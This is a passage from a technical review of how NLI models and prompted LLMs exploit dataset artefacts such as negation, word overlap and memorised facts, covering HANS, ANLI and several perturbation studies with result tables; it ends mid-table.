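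These LLMs date from 2023, and the researchers used their output unfiltered. In a newer test set, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5 to write hypotheses in two styles. For the first, the prompt contained MultiNLI's instructions and examples from its training data. For the second, it also prohibited the best-known clues, such as negation in contradictions. Such a prohibition can cover only clues that someone has already identified. GPT-4's most common contradiction contained no negation, and a rule based on SNLI's clues would not have excluded mentions of a swimming pool.

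## Do models trained on these datasets rely on the clues?

The clues in SNLI and MultiNLI let a classifier predict many of the labels from the hypothesis alone. This shows that a model can use the clues, but a model trained on both the premise and the hypothesis might instead learn how the two sentences relate.

When two rules fit the training data equally well, the data don't determine which one a model learns. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (*Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, 2026) fine-tuned the open LLM LLaMA 3.1 8B on examples that each contained two numbers and an answer, such as 8, 12 and 10. The answer was always 2 more than the first number and 2 less than the second. On new examples where these two rules gave different answers, the model's answers followed the first rule 65% of the time and the second 35%.

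Classifiers given only the hypothesis get about a third of SNLI's pairs wrong, so a model can reduce its training errors by also using the premise. Researchers therefore need to measure how much a trained model depends on each clue, and for which pairs.

### Scores on easy and hard pairs

Gururangan and colleagues made an early attempt to answer this in 2018. They split each test set into an easy set, containing the pairs that their fastText classifier labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and a hard set, containing the rest. They then trained three of the best NLI models of the time on the full training data and tested them on both sets. The MultiNLI figures are for the familiar text sources.

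| Model | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI, easy | MultiNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 92.4% | 69.4% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 92.6% | 71.3% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 93.4% | 72.7% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models rely heavily on artefacts. A model that used exactly the same clues as fastText would score 100% on the easy set and 0% on the hard set. DIIN scored 72.7% on the hard SNLI pairs, about twice what guessing would give, so it must also have used the premises.

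The 21-point gap between DIIN's two SNLI scores is harder to interpret. It probably reflects more than reliance on clues, because the two sets are unlikely to be equally difficult in other respects. The easy set includes many simple inferences, such as from "dog" to "animal", which would be easy even for a model that didn't use the clues. The hard set probably has a higher proportion of wrong or disputed labels, because a hypothesis that looks like a contradiction but is labeled "neutral" is sometimes mislabeled.

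The hard set may also contain clues that fastText could not find. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, illustrated this with two artificial versions of SNLI. For one, they made three copies of every pair, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with that label's name. A hypothesis-only classifier can only guess on this data, but a model that sees the premise can get every pair right without making any inference.

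A premise-only classifier would expose that trick, so their other version hides the label in a combination of two code words. One code word (A, C or E) goes in the premise and the other (B, D or F) in the hypothesis:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in the premise** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **C in the premise** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
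| **E in the premise** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each row and each column contains every label once. A single code word therefore reveals nothing, while the two together determine the label.

Feng and colleagues looked for clues of this kind in the real SNLI. A BERT model scored 70.1% with only the hypothesis and 88.3% with both sentences. With the hypothesis and the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, a gain of 4.5 points, which equals 15% of the pairs that the hypothesis-only model got wrong. In one of these pairs, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the noun is "camera". The model answered "contradiction", presumably because people in SNLI's captions tend to smile at cameras.

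Some of the 15% may not come from artefacts, since the last noun can be real evidence about the scene. For example, a premise that ends in "beach" counts against a hypothesis set in a kitchen. But Feng and colleagues tried only one extra word, so other clues that span both sentences could remain in the hard set. These clues may cause a score on that set to overstate a model's skill, while bad labels may cause it to understate that skill.

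### Changing the premise

A more direct test is to keep the hypothesis, change the premise and see whether the model's answer changes. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) argued against dismissing a model just because its training data contain artefacts. They compared such a model to a person who learns a task from examples that contain giveaways. The person has to use the giveaways when the relevant text is hidden, but may still learn to do the task properly when the full text is available.

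To test this, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI and selected test pairs that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, because these were the most likely to contain clues. They then rewrote 300 premises by hand so that the correct label changed. For example, a hypothesis about a girl riding her ox in a desert contradicted the original premise, which was set in a green field. In the edited premise, she rides the ox through the Sahara, so the premise now entails the hypothesis. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same label as before and get every edited pair wrong.

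RoBERTa was usually right. The table shows its accuracy for each change of label, based on 50 pairs each.

| Label before the edit | Entailment after | Neutral after | Contradiction after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

A word-counting model with access to both sentences scored only 16% on the same pairs, so the edits had not introduced obvious new clues. Srikanth and Rudinger edited another 300 examples from a related dataset, in which a third sentence makes a neutral hypothesis more or less likely. RoBERTa scored about 75% on those, compared with 50% for guessing. They concluded that partial-input baselines, such as hypothesis-only classifiers, are "agnostic warning signs", meaning that a high baseline score shows only that models trained on the data might be ignoring the premise.

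The results show that RoBERTa uses the premise, but they don't rule out that it also uses clues. It averaged about 73% on the edited SNLI pairs, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. It scored only 42% on pairs that changed from neutral to entailment, which is too far below the other figures to be chance. If RoBERTa had learned to treat long, detailed hypotheses as neutral, it would often miss an entailment even after the premise was edited to confirm the details.

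Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the test so they could apply it to more models and datasets. They took pairs that a model had labelled as entailments or contradictions and replaced each premise with one from a randomly chosen pair. The new premise is almost always unrelated to the hypothesis, so the correct label becomes neutral. They confirmed this by hand for 50 MultiNLI pairs. They left out SNLI because the new label was neutral in only 70% of a sample, as many SNLI captions describe similar people and scenes.

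Twelve models fine-tuned on MultiNLI changed their answers for only 47% to 82% of the swapped premises. The model with the lowest figure had barely learned the task, and without it the range is 64% to 82%. In the remaining cases, the models still predicted entailment or contradiction between two unrelated sentences. In five of the six model families, the larger version was more accurate on MultiNLI but changed its answer less often than the smaller one.

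Models that Elazar and colleagues trained on two other datasets did much better, changing their answers at least 97% of the time. The datasets were RTE, a small one from the early textual entailment competitions, and WANLI, which crowd workers and an LLM created together. Hypothesis-only classifiers are also much weaker on these two datasets than on MultiNLI.

However, models do not always rely on strong clues, so whether a model uses a clue has to be tested on the model itself. On SQuAD 2.0, a collection of reading comprehension questions, models scored above 93% when researchers replaced the passage with an unrelated one and inserted the possible answer. But models trained on the real passages changed their answers in at least 97% of swaps.

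The two studies' NLI results seem to conflict, but their tests differed. An edited premise in Srikanth and Rudinger's test contains information that determines the label, while a swapped premise contains none. Models could produce both results if they use the premise when it is informative and rely on the hypothesis otherwise. This explanation is a conjecture, because the studies also used different datasets and Elazar and colleagues trained their models for ten passes through the data instead of two.

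Elazar and colleagues also added pairs with swapped premises to the training data of one model, T5-large. The model then changed its answer 99.7% of the time, up from 71.5%. Its accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs stayed at 89.3%, so nobody could have detected the problem or its disappearance from that score.

### Removing one pattern at a time

Neither test identifies the particular clue a model uses. Ravuru and Srivastava separately tested each of the ten surface patterns they had found in MultiNLI. An LLM rewrote pairs to remove a pattern while keeping the correct label, and a second LLM checked the result. If a model relies on the pattern, removing it should lower the probability the model gives to the label associated with that pattern.

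BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns by this measure, and RoBERTa on six. The three patterns that affected only BERT were all associated with contradiction. Reducing the number of words the sentences share lowered the probability of "entailment" by 11 to 15 percentage points, depending on how the researchers defined overlap. Removing negation from the hypothesis lowered the probability of "contradiction" by about 8 points.

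The pattern most strongly associated with a label in the data was the one for which neither model passed the test. It combines "always", "all" or "every" in the premise with "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong correlation doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. But removing the pattern lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.4 points on average, nearly as much as removing negation did. The pattern occurs in only about 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples for a statistically reliable result.

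In a check of 100 edits, six did not keep the correct label. When several patterns occurred in the same pair, the LLM removed them together, so each figure is an upper limit on the effect of a single pattern. But the same procedure showed no significant effect for any of the 13 word patterns the researchers could test in two collections of film reviews.

### The three rules that HANS tests

The large effect of shared words is consistent with an older and better-known result from HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which McCoy and colleagues designed in 2019 to detect reliance on lexical overlap and two narrower versions of this shortcut. Swapping the premise cannot reveal this reliance, because two unrelated sentences share few words, so a model that used overlap would correctly stop answering "entailment".

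| Heuristic | The premise supposedly entails | Example where the heuristic works | Example where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any hypothesis made up of its words | "The lawyer was advised by the actor" / "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctors visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" / "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The senator near the lawyer danced" / "The lawyer danced" |
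| Constituent | Any complete phrase or clause in it | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" / "The actor slept" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" / "The actor slept" |

The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, because every complete clause in the premise is an unbroken run of words. The subsequence heuristic is in turn a special case of the lexical overlap heuristic, because every such run contains only words from the premise.

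McCoy and colleagues expected models to learn these heuristics because MultiNLI's training pairs rarely contradict them. Each row in the next table includes the cases in the rows below it.

| Heuristic | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it | How often it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

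Even the 261 exceptions do little to make a model learn sentence structure. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle all 133 with one more shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis drops a negation. That leaves 128 counterexamples among 392,702 training pairs.

To build the test, McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates for each heuristic, five where it gives the right answer and five where it doesn't. In one template for the subsequence heuristic, the premise is "The N₁ P the N₂ V" and the hypothesis is "The N₂ V", which does not follow. N₁ and N₂ are nouns, P is a preposition and V is a verb. They generated 1,000 examples from each of the 30 templates, or 30,000 in all.

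They also tried to rule out other reasons for failure. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so a model could not reject a hypothesis for being absurd, as it could with "the book read the student". Some examples depend on verbs that can be used in more than one way, such as "believed", which can be followed by a person or a clause. For these, they used only verbs that occurred at least 50 times in each relevant construction in MultiNLI's training data.

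HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because it is often unclear whether a failed inference is neutral or a contradiction. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may or may not have helped the judge as well. McCoy and colleagues therefore counted an answer of either "neutral" or "contradiction" as "non-entailment".

### The first results

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI: Decomposable Attention, which ignores word order; ESIM, which processes words in sequence; SPINN, which combines phrases according to a grammatical analysis of the sentence; and the smaller version of BERT. The table shows their accuracy on MultiNLI and on the six parts of HANS.

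| Model | MultiNLI | Entailment: overlap | Entailment: subsequence | Entailment: constituent | Non-entailment: overlap | Non-entailment: subsequence | Non-entailment: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

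All four models answered "entailment" almost every time. BERT did so somewhat less often, but its successes were concentrated in a few templates. It was right on 39% of examples like "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists," which does not entail "The presidents saw the tourists." It was right about half the time when the hypothesis was a clause that the premise introduced with a word such as "if" or "unless." When the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as with the doctors and the lawyer, its accuracy was 0%.

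BERT could probably tell subjects from objects despite scoring 0%. Earlier work had shown that it handles subject-verb agreement well, which requires much the same distinction. McCoy and colleagues concluded that MultiNLI provided too little training signal for the model to learn to apply this information to inference. Their retraining experiment supports this, since BERT made almost no errors on HANS once they added similar examples to its training data.

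### Why errors on one label matter more than a low average

BERT's overall accuracy on HANS was about 55%. This figure alone would suggest that the model was guessing, perhaps because the sentences were strange or difficult. Splitting the answers by label rules that out. Let e be the share of true entailments that a model labels "entailment", and f the share of non-entailments that it wrongly labels "entailment". HANS has equal numbers of each, so:

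accuracy = ½ + (e − f)/2

Accuracy depends only on the difference between e and f. A model that guesses and a model that always answers "entailment" both score 50%, although they behave very differently.

| | e | f | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Following the heuristics without exception | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| BERT | 97% | 88% | 55% |
| Crowd workers | 75% | 23% | 76% |

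BERT's results are close to what McCoy and colleagues predicted for a model that follows the heuristics, and far from what guessing would produce.

The human scores help rule out the possibility that the examples are simply too hard. Ninety-five crowd workers averaged 76% on HANS, compared with 92% for workers in a separate study of MultiNLI, so HANS is harder for people. Three linguists who had not heard of the project scored 97%. The workers' score is probably a little high, because McCoy and colleagues excluded another 105 who failed at least one very simple control question. More importantly, the workers were about equally accurate on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), so whatever confused them did not bias them toward one answer.

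A low average on another dataset is much harder to interpret. *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks* (2018) reports that six models lost 24.9 points on average when the test pairs came from a different dataset than the training pairs. BERT fell from 84.0% on MultiNLI to 55.0% on SICK. Some of the loss comes from differences in how the datasets are labeled. A BERT model trained on SNLI predicted "contradiction" for a pair of sentences about a child running over fallen leaves and a child lying on a leaf-covered road. That would be right under SNLI's assumption that both sentences describe the same scene, but SICK labels the pair neutral.

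HANS alone cannot show that word overlap leads models to answer "entailment", because all of its hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, and so it has no low-overlap pairs for comparison. A model that answered "entailment" for another reason, such as the short and simple sentences, would produce the same scores. However, the four models did not favour "entailment" in this way on MultiNLI, where their accuracy was much higher. Ravuru and Srivastava's edits provide better evidence that overlap is responsible, because they changed the overlap within MultiNLI pairs and the probability of "entailment" fell.

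### Do the same errors appear in later experiments?

The 2018 and 2019 results come from models that few people would now choose for NLI. Later experiments show that the problem persists when researchers repeat the same training, and that it varies from model to model. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) fine-tuned the smaller BERT on MultiNLI ten times with different random seeds. On average, the models scored 84% on MultiNLI and 52% on HANS, where they answered "entailment" for 94.7% of the examples. By the formula above, they correctly labeled 97% of the entailments and 7% of the non-entailments.

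This confirms the original finding with current software, but only for a model from 2018 trained for three passes through the data. Min and colleagues note that training for more than ten passes significantly improves the score on HANS.

How much a model relies on the clues also depends on its encoder. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments with models trained on MultiNLI, BERT again scored 52% on HANS, while a RoBERTa model of similar size scored 74%. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the difference to RoBERTa's stronger pre-training.

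## Do large language models use the same clues without being fine-tuned on these datasets?

Models such as BERT and RoBERTa can learn the crowd workers' habits when they are fine-tuned on MultiNLI. A prompted LLM has no such training, but it could have learned the same habits in pre-training, from copies of the datasets on the web or from ordinary text. When Proebsting and Poliak asked LLMs to write hypotheses, the results contained many of the same clues as those written by SNLI's workers, so some of these associations may not be specific to the datasets.

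### Early tests on challenge sets

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested eight LLMs on 3,000 MultiNLI pairs and on parts of HANS. It also added true but irrelevant statements containing a negation, such as "and green is not red", to the MultiNLI hypotheses. The table shows four models' accuracy when the prompt contained no solved examples. The HANS columns cover only non-entailments, on which BERT scored 16%, 4% and 16% in 2019.

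| Model | MultiNLI | HANS: overlap | HANS: subsequence | HANS: constituent | MultiNLI with added negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 80.0% | 54.3% |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2% | 97.7% | 48.6% | 47.2% | 53.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.7% | 83.8% | 58.3% | 40.2% | 39.8% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 54.3% | 42.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 54.6% |

GPT-4 made no errors when the hypothesis merely rearranged the premise's words, but it accepted about a quarter of the hypotheses that were subsequences of the premise but did not follow from it. The added negation reduced its accuracy by 31 points and made it answer "contradiction" more often, as one would expect if it used negation as a clue. Distraction probably caused part of this drop, because repeated additions without negation, such as "and red is red", also reduced its accuracy, to 67.4%.

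LLaMA 2 13B appears to follow the HANS heuristics to an extreme degree. But it also tended to answer "entailment" on ordinary MultiNLI pairs, so its HANS scores may partly reflect a general bias towards that answer.

Prompting the models to reason step by step before answering usually helped. On the constituent pairs, LLaMA 2 13B's score rose from 0.8% to 41.7% and GPT-4's from 80.0% to 94.0%. But on the subsequence pairs, GPT-4's score fell from 73.5% to 61.3%.

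### Deleting words from the sentences

Researchers can also look for shortcuts by deleting words that a reader would need. *NLI Data Sanity Check* (Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues, 2021) removed every noun from MultiNLI's development pairs. A BERT model fine-tuned on intact pairs still labelled 69.8% of them correctly, compared with 83.7% before the deletion. One pair that it correctly labelled a contradiction has the premise "To be sure, not all are" and the hypothesis "Every single is a".

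When the nouns are deleted from a sentence pair, a reader may not know what it is about but can still see that "not all" conflicts with "every single". A model that answers correctly without the nouns is therefore not always relying on an artefact. It may also guess some of the missing words. In *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022) deleted the nouns from a paraphrase dataset and had RoBERTa guess the first one in each sentence. It was right 14.7% of the time. A single score on sentences with deleted words is thus hard to interpret, and comparing scores across datasets or kinds of sentence pair is more informative.

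Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made such comparisons with eight LLMs in November 2026. They deleted all words of one class, such as nouns or verbs, from both sentences. In other tests they shuffled the words, removed the premise, or kept only the nouns and verbs. They then calculated how much of its above-chance accuracy each model retained:

R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

Here s_pert is the accuracy on the altered pairs, s_clean the accuracy on the intact pairs, and c the accuracy of guessing, which is 33.3% with three labels. An R of 100 means no loss, and an R of 0 means a fall to chance. For example, a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on MultiNLI scored 87.8% on intact pairs and had an R of 72 without nouns. Its accuracy without nouns was therefore about:

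s_pert = 33.3 + 0.72 × (87.8 − 33.3) ≈ 72.5%

The measured figure was 72.8%, and the difference comes from rounding R.

### Correcting for a preferred answer

Raw accuracy can understate how well an LLM handles damaged input, because such input pushes many LLMs towards one answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MultiNLI pairs when their nouns were removed, compared with 52% when the pairs were intact. Such a model may still give "contradiction" a higher probability for true contradictions than for other pairs, but not high enough to change its answer.

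Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this with centred accuracy. For each kind of alteration, they averaged each answer's score over all pairs and subtracted that average from the answer's score for the individual pair. The answer with the largest difference became the prediction. The table shows an invented example with log probabilities as scores.

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
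|---|---|---|---|
| Score for this pair | −2.5 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Mean score over all pairs | −2.6 | −0.2 | −2.5 |
| Difference | +0.1 | −0.5 | +1.6 |

"Neutral" has the highest raw score, but it almost always does with this model. "Contradiction" scores much higher than usual, so the method predicts "contradiction". The method doesn't use the correct labels.

The correction makes a large difference for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With nouns removed, it retained 22% of its above-chance MultiNLI accuracy by the raw measure and 49% by the centred one. Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 do not return scores for their answers, so their results use raw accuracy and may be too low.

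### A dataset written to defeat models

For comparison, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used Adversarial NLI (ANLI), which Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Adversarial NLI*. As with MultiNLI, crowd workers wrote hypotheses to fit a given label, but the premises were longer passages and the workers tried to make a model mislabel the pair. If the model labelled it correctly, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. When the model was wrong, two other workers checked the label, and a third settled any disagreement. The test sets contain only pairs that the model mislabelled and whose intended label the checkers confirmed.

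In the first round, the opponent was a BERT model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. Nie and colleagues used stronger RoBERTa models in the second and third rounds and added each round's pairs to the training data for the next opponent. The three rounds produced 162,865 training pairs and 3,200 test pairs. In one pair, the premise describes a goose running onto a rugby field and the crowd chanting its name. It entails the hypothesis that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, but the model labeled the pair "neutral".

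ANLI's collection procedure tends to exclude hypotheses with familiar clues, because the model that annotators try to fool usually labels those correctly. A hypothesis-only RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored 62% on MultiNLI but only 29% to 33% on the ANLI rounds, no better than guessing. ANLI still has clues of its own, since the classifier scored 43% to 50% on the three rounds when its training data included ANLI's hypotheses.

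ANLI was also difficult for LLMs in 2024. None of the Llama 3.1 and Mistral models that Madaan and colleagues tested exceeded 70% on the third round, even with solved examples in the prompt. The next table shows the 2026 results, with ANLI figures averaged over the three rounds. The "intact" columns show raw accuracy, and the other columns show R.

| System | MultiNLI, intact | ANLI, intact | MultiNLI, no nouns | ANLI, no nouns | MultiNLI, shuffled | ANLI, shuffled |
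|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8% | 56.1% | 72 | 24 | – | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 75.2% | 63 | 29 | 46 | 15 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 61.6% | 70 | 19 | 52 | 2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 51.4% | 68 | 14 | 52 | 2 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 55.6% | 47 | 25 | 32 | 18 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 71.4% | 56 | 26 | 46 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 57.7% | 49 | 25 | 42 | 21 |
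| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 63.6% | 36 | 23 | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 71.8% | 77.9% | 43 | 38 | – | – |

On inputs without nouns, the systems that answer directly each retained 36% to 72% of their above-chance accuracy on MultiNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. The two OLMo models, which differ in size but had the same training data, retained almost equal shares on MultiNLI, so size made little difference. Both the fine-tuned encoder and the prompted LLMs retained more on MultiNLI than on ANLI, so the difference probably comes from the datasets.

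Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, is the exception and retained nearly as much on ANLI as on MultiNLI. This is one model tested on 400 pairs per task, so it's too early to say that reasoning removes the contrast.

The contrast between MultiNLI and ANLI also depends on which words are removed. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed verbs, the open LLMs (the first four in the table) retained 66% to 79% on MultiNLI and 49% to 60% on ANLI, a much smaller difference. Removing adverbs hurt them less on ANLI than on MultiNLI. Many ANLI passages come from Wikipedia, and Nie and colleagues found that about a third of the pairs they examined in the first two rounds involved numbers or dates. ANLI may therefore depend more on nouns for reasons unrelated to artefacts.

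### Memorisation or shortcuts?

An LLM might also do well on damaged MultiNLI pairs because it saw the originals in pre-training. MultiNLI is older than ANLI and widely copied, so memorisation could explain the contrast between them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for evidence of this in three ways:

- They masked one word in each pair and asked Qwen3.8-27B to supply it. Excluding words that also appeared elsewhere in the pair, the model recovered 29% in MultiNLI and 27% to 34% in the ANLI rounds.
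- They measured how much probability models gave to the least likely words in each pair, since a memorised text should contain few surprises. For OLMo 3 32B, the first two ANLI rounds looked the most familiar. Qwen3.8-27B showed no such pattern.
- They searched OLMo's public pre-training data for 13-word sequences from the pairs. They found 21% of MultiNLI's premises, compared with 72% and 71% in the first two ANLI rounds. Long hypotheses rarely appeared for either dataset.

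Seeing the text does not seem to make models robust, since they were not more robust on ANLI, where they had seen more of it. Exposure also made no clear difference within the datasets. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compared pairs whose premises they had found with the remaining pairs, for four models and five kinds of alteration. Only 7 of 80 comparisons showed a statistically reliable difference, and those went in both directions. Chance alone would produce about four.

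The search could detect only exact copies, and it covered the data for OLMo 2, the predecessor of the models they tested. It also provides little evidence about hypotheses, because it found so few of them. But Madaan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about intact pairs. They trained two Llama-style models themselves, looked for overlap between the test pairs and the training text, and found that the overlap had virtually no effect on NLI scores.

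The shortcut explanation instead predicts that damaging the text will lower performance less on pairs with a clue in the hypothesis, unless the damage removes the clue. To test this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used a simple hypothesis-only classifier to divide MultiNLI into easy and hard pairs, as Gururangan and colleagues had done. Easy pairs made up 54.3%. OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on easy pairs than on hard ones when nouns were removed, 10.2 points less when words were shuffled and 18.1 points less when the premise was removed. OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.8-27B showed the same pattern, though the difference for Qwen was only 2.0 points when nouns were removed.

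The pattern reversed when only nouns and verbs remained, with easy pairs losing 2.3 to 4.4 points more than hard ones in these three models. This alteration removes function words, including the negations that hint at contradiction. Negation seems to matter especially. The software that sorted the words classes "not" and "never" as adverbs, and putting adverbs back raised R by 19 to 24 points on MultiNLI for the open LLMs, but by no more than 5 on ANLI.

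The other five LLMs did not fit the prediction well on MultiNLI. Muse Glimmer 30B showed the expected difference only when verbs were removed or words were shuffled, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only when the premise was removed. Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 showed no reliable difference. GPT-4o showed the opposite when nouns were removed, losing 9.2 points more on easy pairs than on hard ones. These models may use clues that the simple classifier cannot detect, such as lexical overlap. Memorisation also remains possible for the models available only through a provider's service, because their training data are unknown.

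### New pairs that no model had seen

To rule out memorisation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis created a set of 368 new pairs, with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other LLMs wrote hypotheses that were either in MultiNLI's style or "cue-free", without the best-known clues. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs, and the researchers kept only those on which every label matched the intended one. The final set has 168 pairs in MultiNLI's style, 148 cue-free pairs and 52 naturally occurring pairs taken from earlier and later versions of Wikipedia articles.

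The table compares the first two groups. Its first column shows accuracy on intact cue-free pairs, and the other columns show values of R.

| Model | Cue-free, intact | MultiNLI style, no nouns | Cue-free, no nouns | MultiNLI style, only nouns and verbs | Cue-free, only nouns and verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97.3% | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 98.0% | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
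| OLMo 3 7B | 94.6% | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98.0% | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 94.6% | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.6% | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 93.2% | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 93.9% | 50 | 42 | – | – |

When nouns were removed, all eight LLMs retained more of their performance on the pairs in MultiNLI's style. When only nouns and verbs were kept, all seven LLMs that took this test retained more on the cue-free pairs. Memorisation cannot explain either result. The hosted models and Grok 4.7 also behaved as the shortcut explanation predicts on these pairs, although they had not done so on MultiNLI itself. Within the MultiNLI-style group, removing nouns cost the models 11 to 28 fewer points on pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right than on the rest, and this difference was statistically reliable for seven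 of the eight models.

This is the strongest evidence that LLMs use the clues without fine-tuning, but it comes from a small set. Some of the differences are only a few points, and the results are not independent because all the models answered the same pairs. Most pairs had a single annotator, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker. The cue-free hypotheses were also longer, so keeping only nouns and verbs may have left more information in them. They still contained some clues, since the hypothesis-only classifier scored 41.9% on them, compared with 65.5% on the other group.

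All eight LLMs scored between 93% and 98% on the intact cue-free pairs. They can therefore draw these inferences without the familiar clues, even though they use clues on damaged pairs. The intact pairs were fairly easy, because the researchers had discarded any that the volunteers found doubtful.

### Clues from pre-training

LLMs can also answer using knowledge from their training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested five of them on BioASQ, a collection of yes/no biomedical questions with passages of evidence. Without the passages, the models retained 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, compared with 26% to 51% on MultiNLI without the premises. A classifier given only the questions did no better than always choosing the most common answer, so the LLMs were probably using medical knowledge.

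A model's knowledge becomes a misleading clue in NLI when a hypothesis is true but doesn't follow from the premise. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* by replacing the verb phrase of each premise with a random one. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails that he is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. They also asked each model separately whether the hypothesis was true.

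When given random premises, LLaMA 65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 540B were about twice as likely to answer "entailment" wrongly if they had labelled the hypothesis as true. McKenna and colleagues call this attestation bias. A manual check found that about 10% of the random premises did entail the hypothesis, so some answers counted as wrong were correct. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the bias resembles a hypothesis-only shortcut but comes from pre-training instead of artefacts in a labelled dataset. Removing artefacts from the hypotheses would therefore not eliminate the bias.

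Names seem to trigger the remembered facts. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", just as "Helsinki exports tons of apples" entails "Helsinki exports apples". GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the entailments with their original names, but only 55.3% after McKenna and colleagues substituted other common names of the same type.

They also found that the models were 1.6 to 2 times as likely to answer "entailment" wrongly when the premise's verb phrase was rarer than the hypothesis's. This clue is partly valid, because specific words such as "whisper" entail general ones such as "talk", and general words tend to be more common. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (Cheng, Wang and Steedman, 2025) found the same tendency in four later LLMs, which scored 8 to 14 points lower when word frequency pointed to the wrong answer. Fine-tuning on NLI data widened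 this gap.

More recent models seem to rely on memory mainly when the text gives no answer. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave three commercial LLMs short texts about ordinary people who shared names with celebrities, and asked for details such as occupation. The task is text annotation, but a text that leaves the question open corresponds to a neutral premise in NLI. When the text contradicted the celebrity's real details, none of the models gave the memorized answer. When the text didn't mention occupation, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's occupation 17 percentage points more often than for invented names. A one-sentence reminder that the person might only share a celebrity's name eliminated this effect. In 2023, by contrast, McKenna and colleagues had found that telling models to ignore memorized information changed little.

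## What does fine-tuning on part of a challenge set measure?

Liu and colleagues proposed inoculation by fine-tuning in 2019 to find out whether a model fails a challenge set because of its training data or because of its own limits. In the analogy, the challenge examples are a small dose of a pathogen. Most of their experiments used the stress tests that Naik and colleagues built in 2018.

### The six stress tests

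Four of the tests alter existing MultiNLI pairs without changing the correct label. The other two, on numbers and antonyms, consist of new pairs.

| Test | Construction | Example |
|---|---|---|
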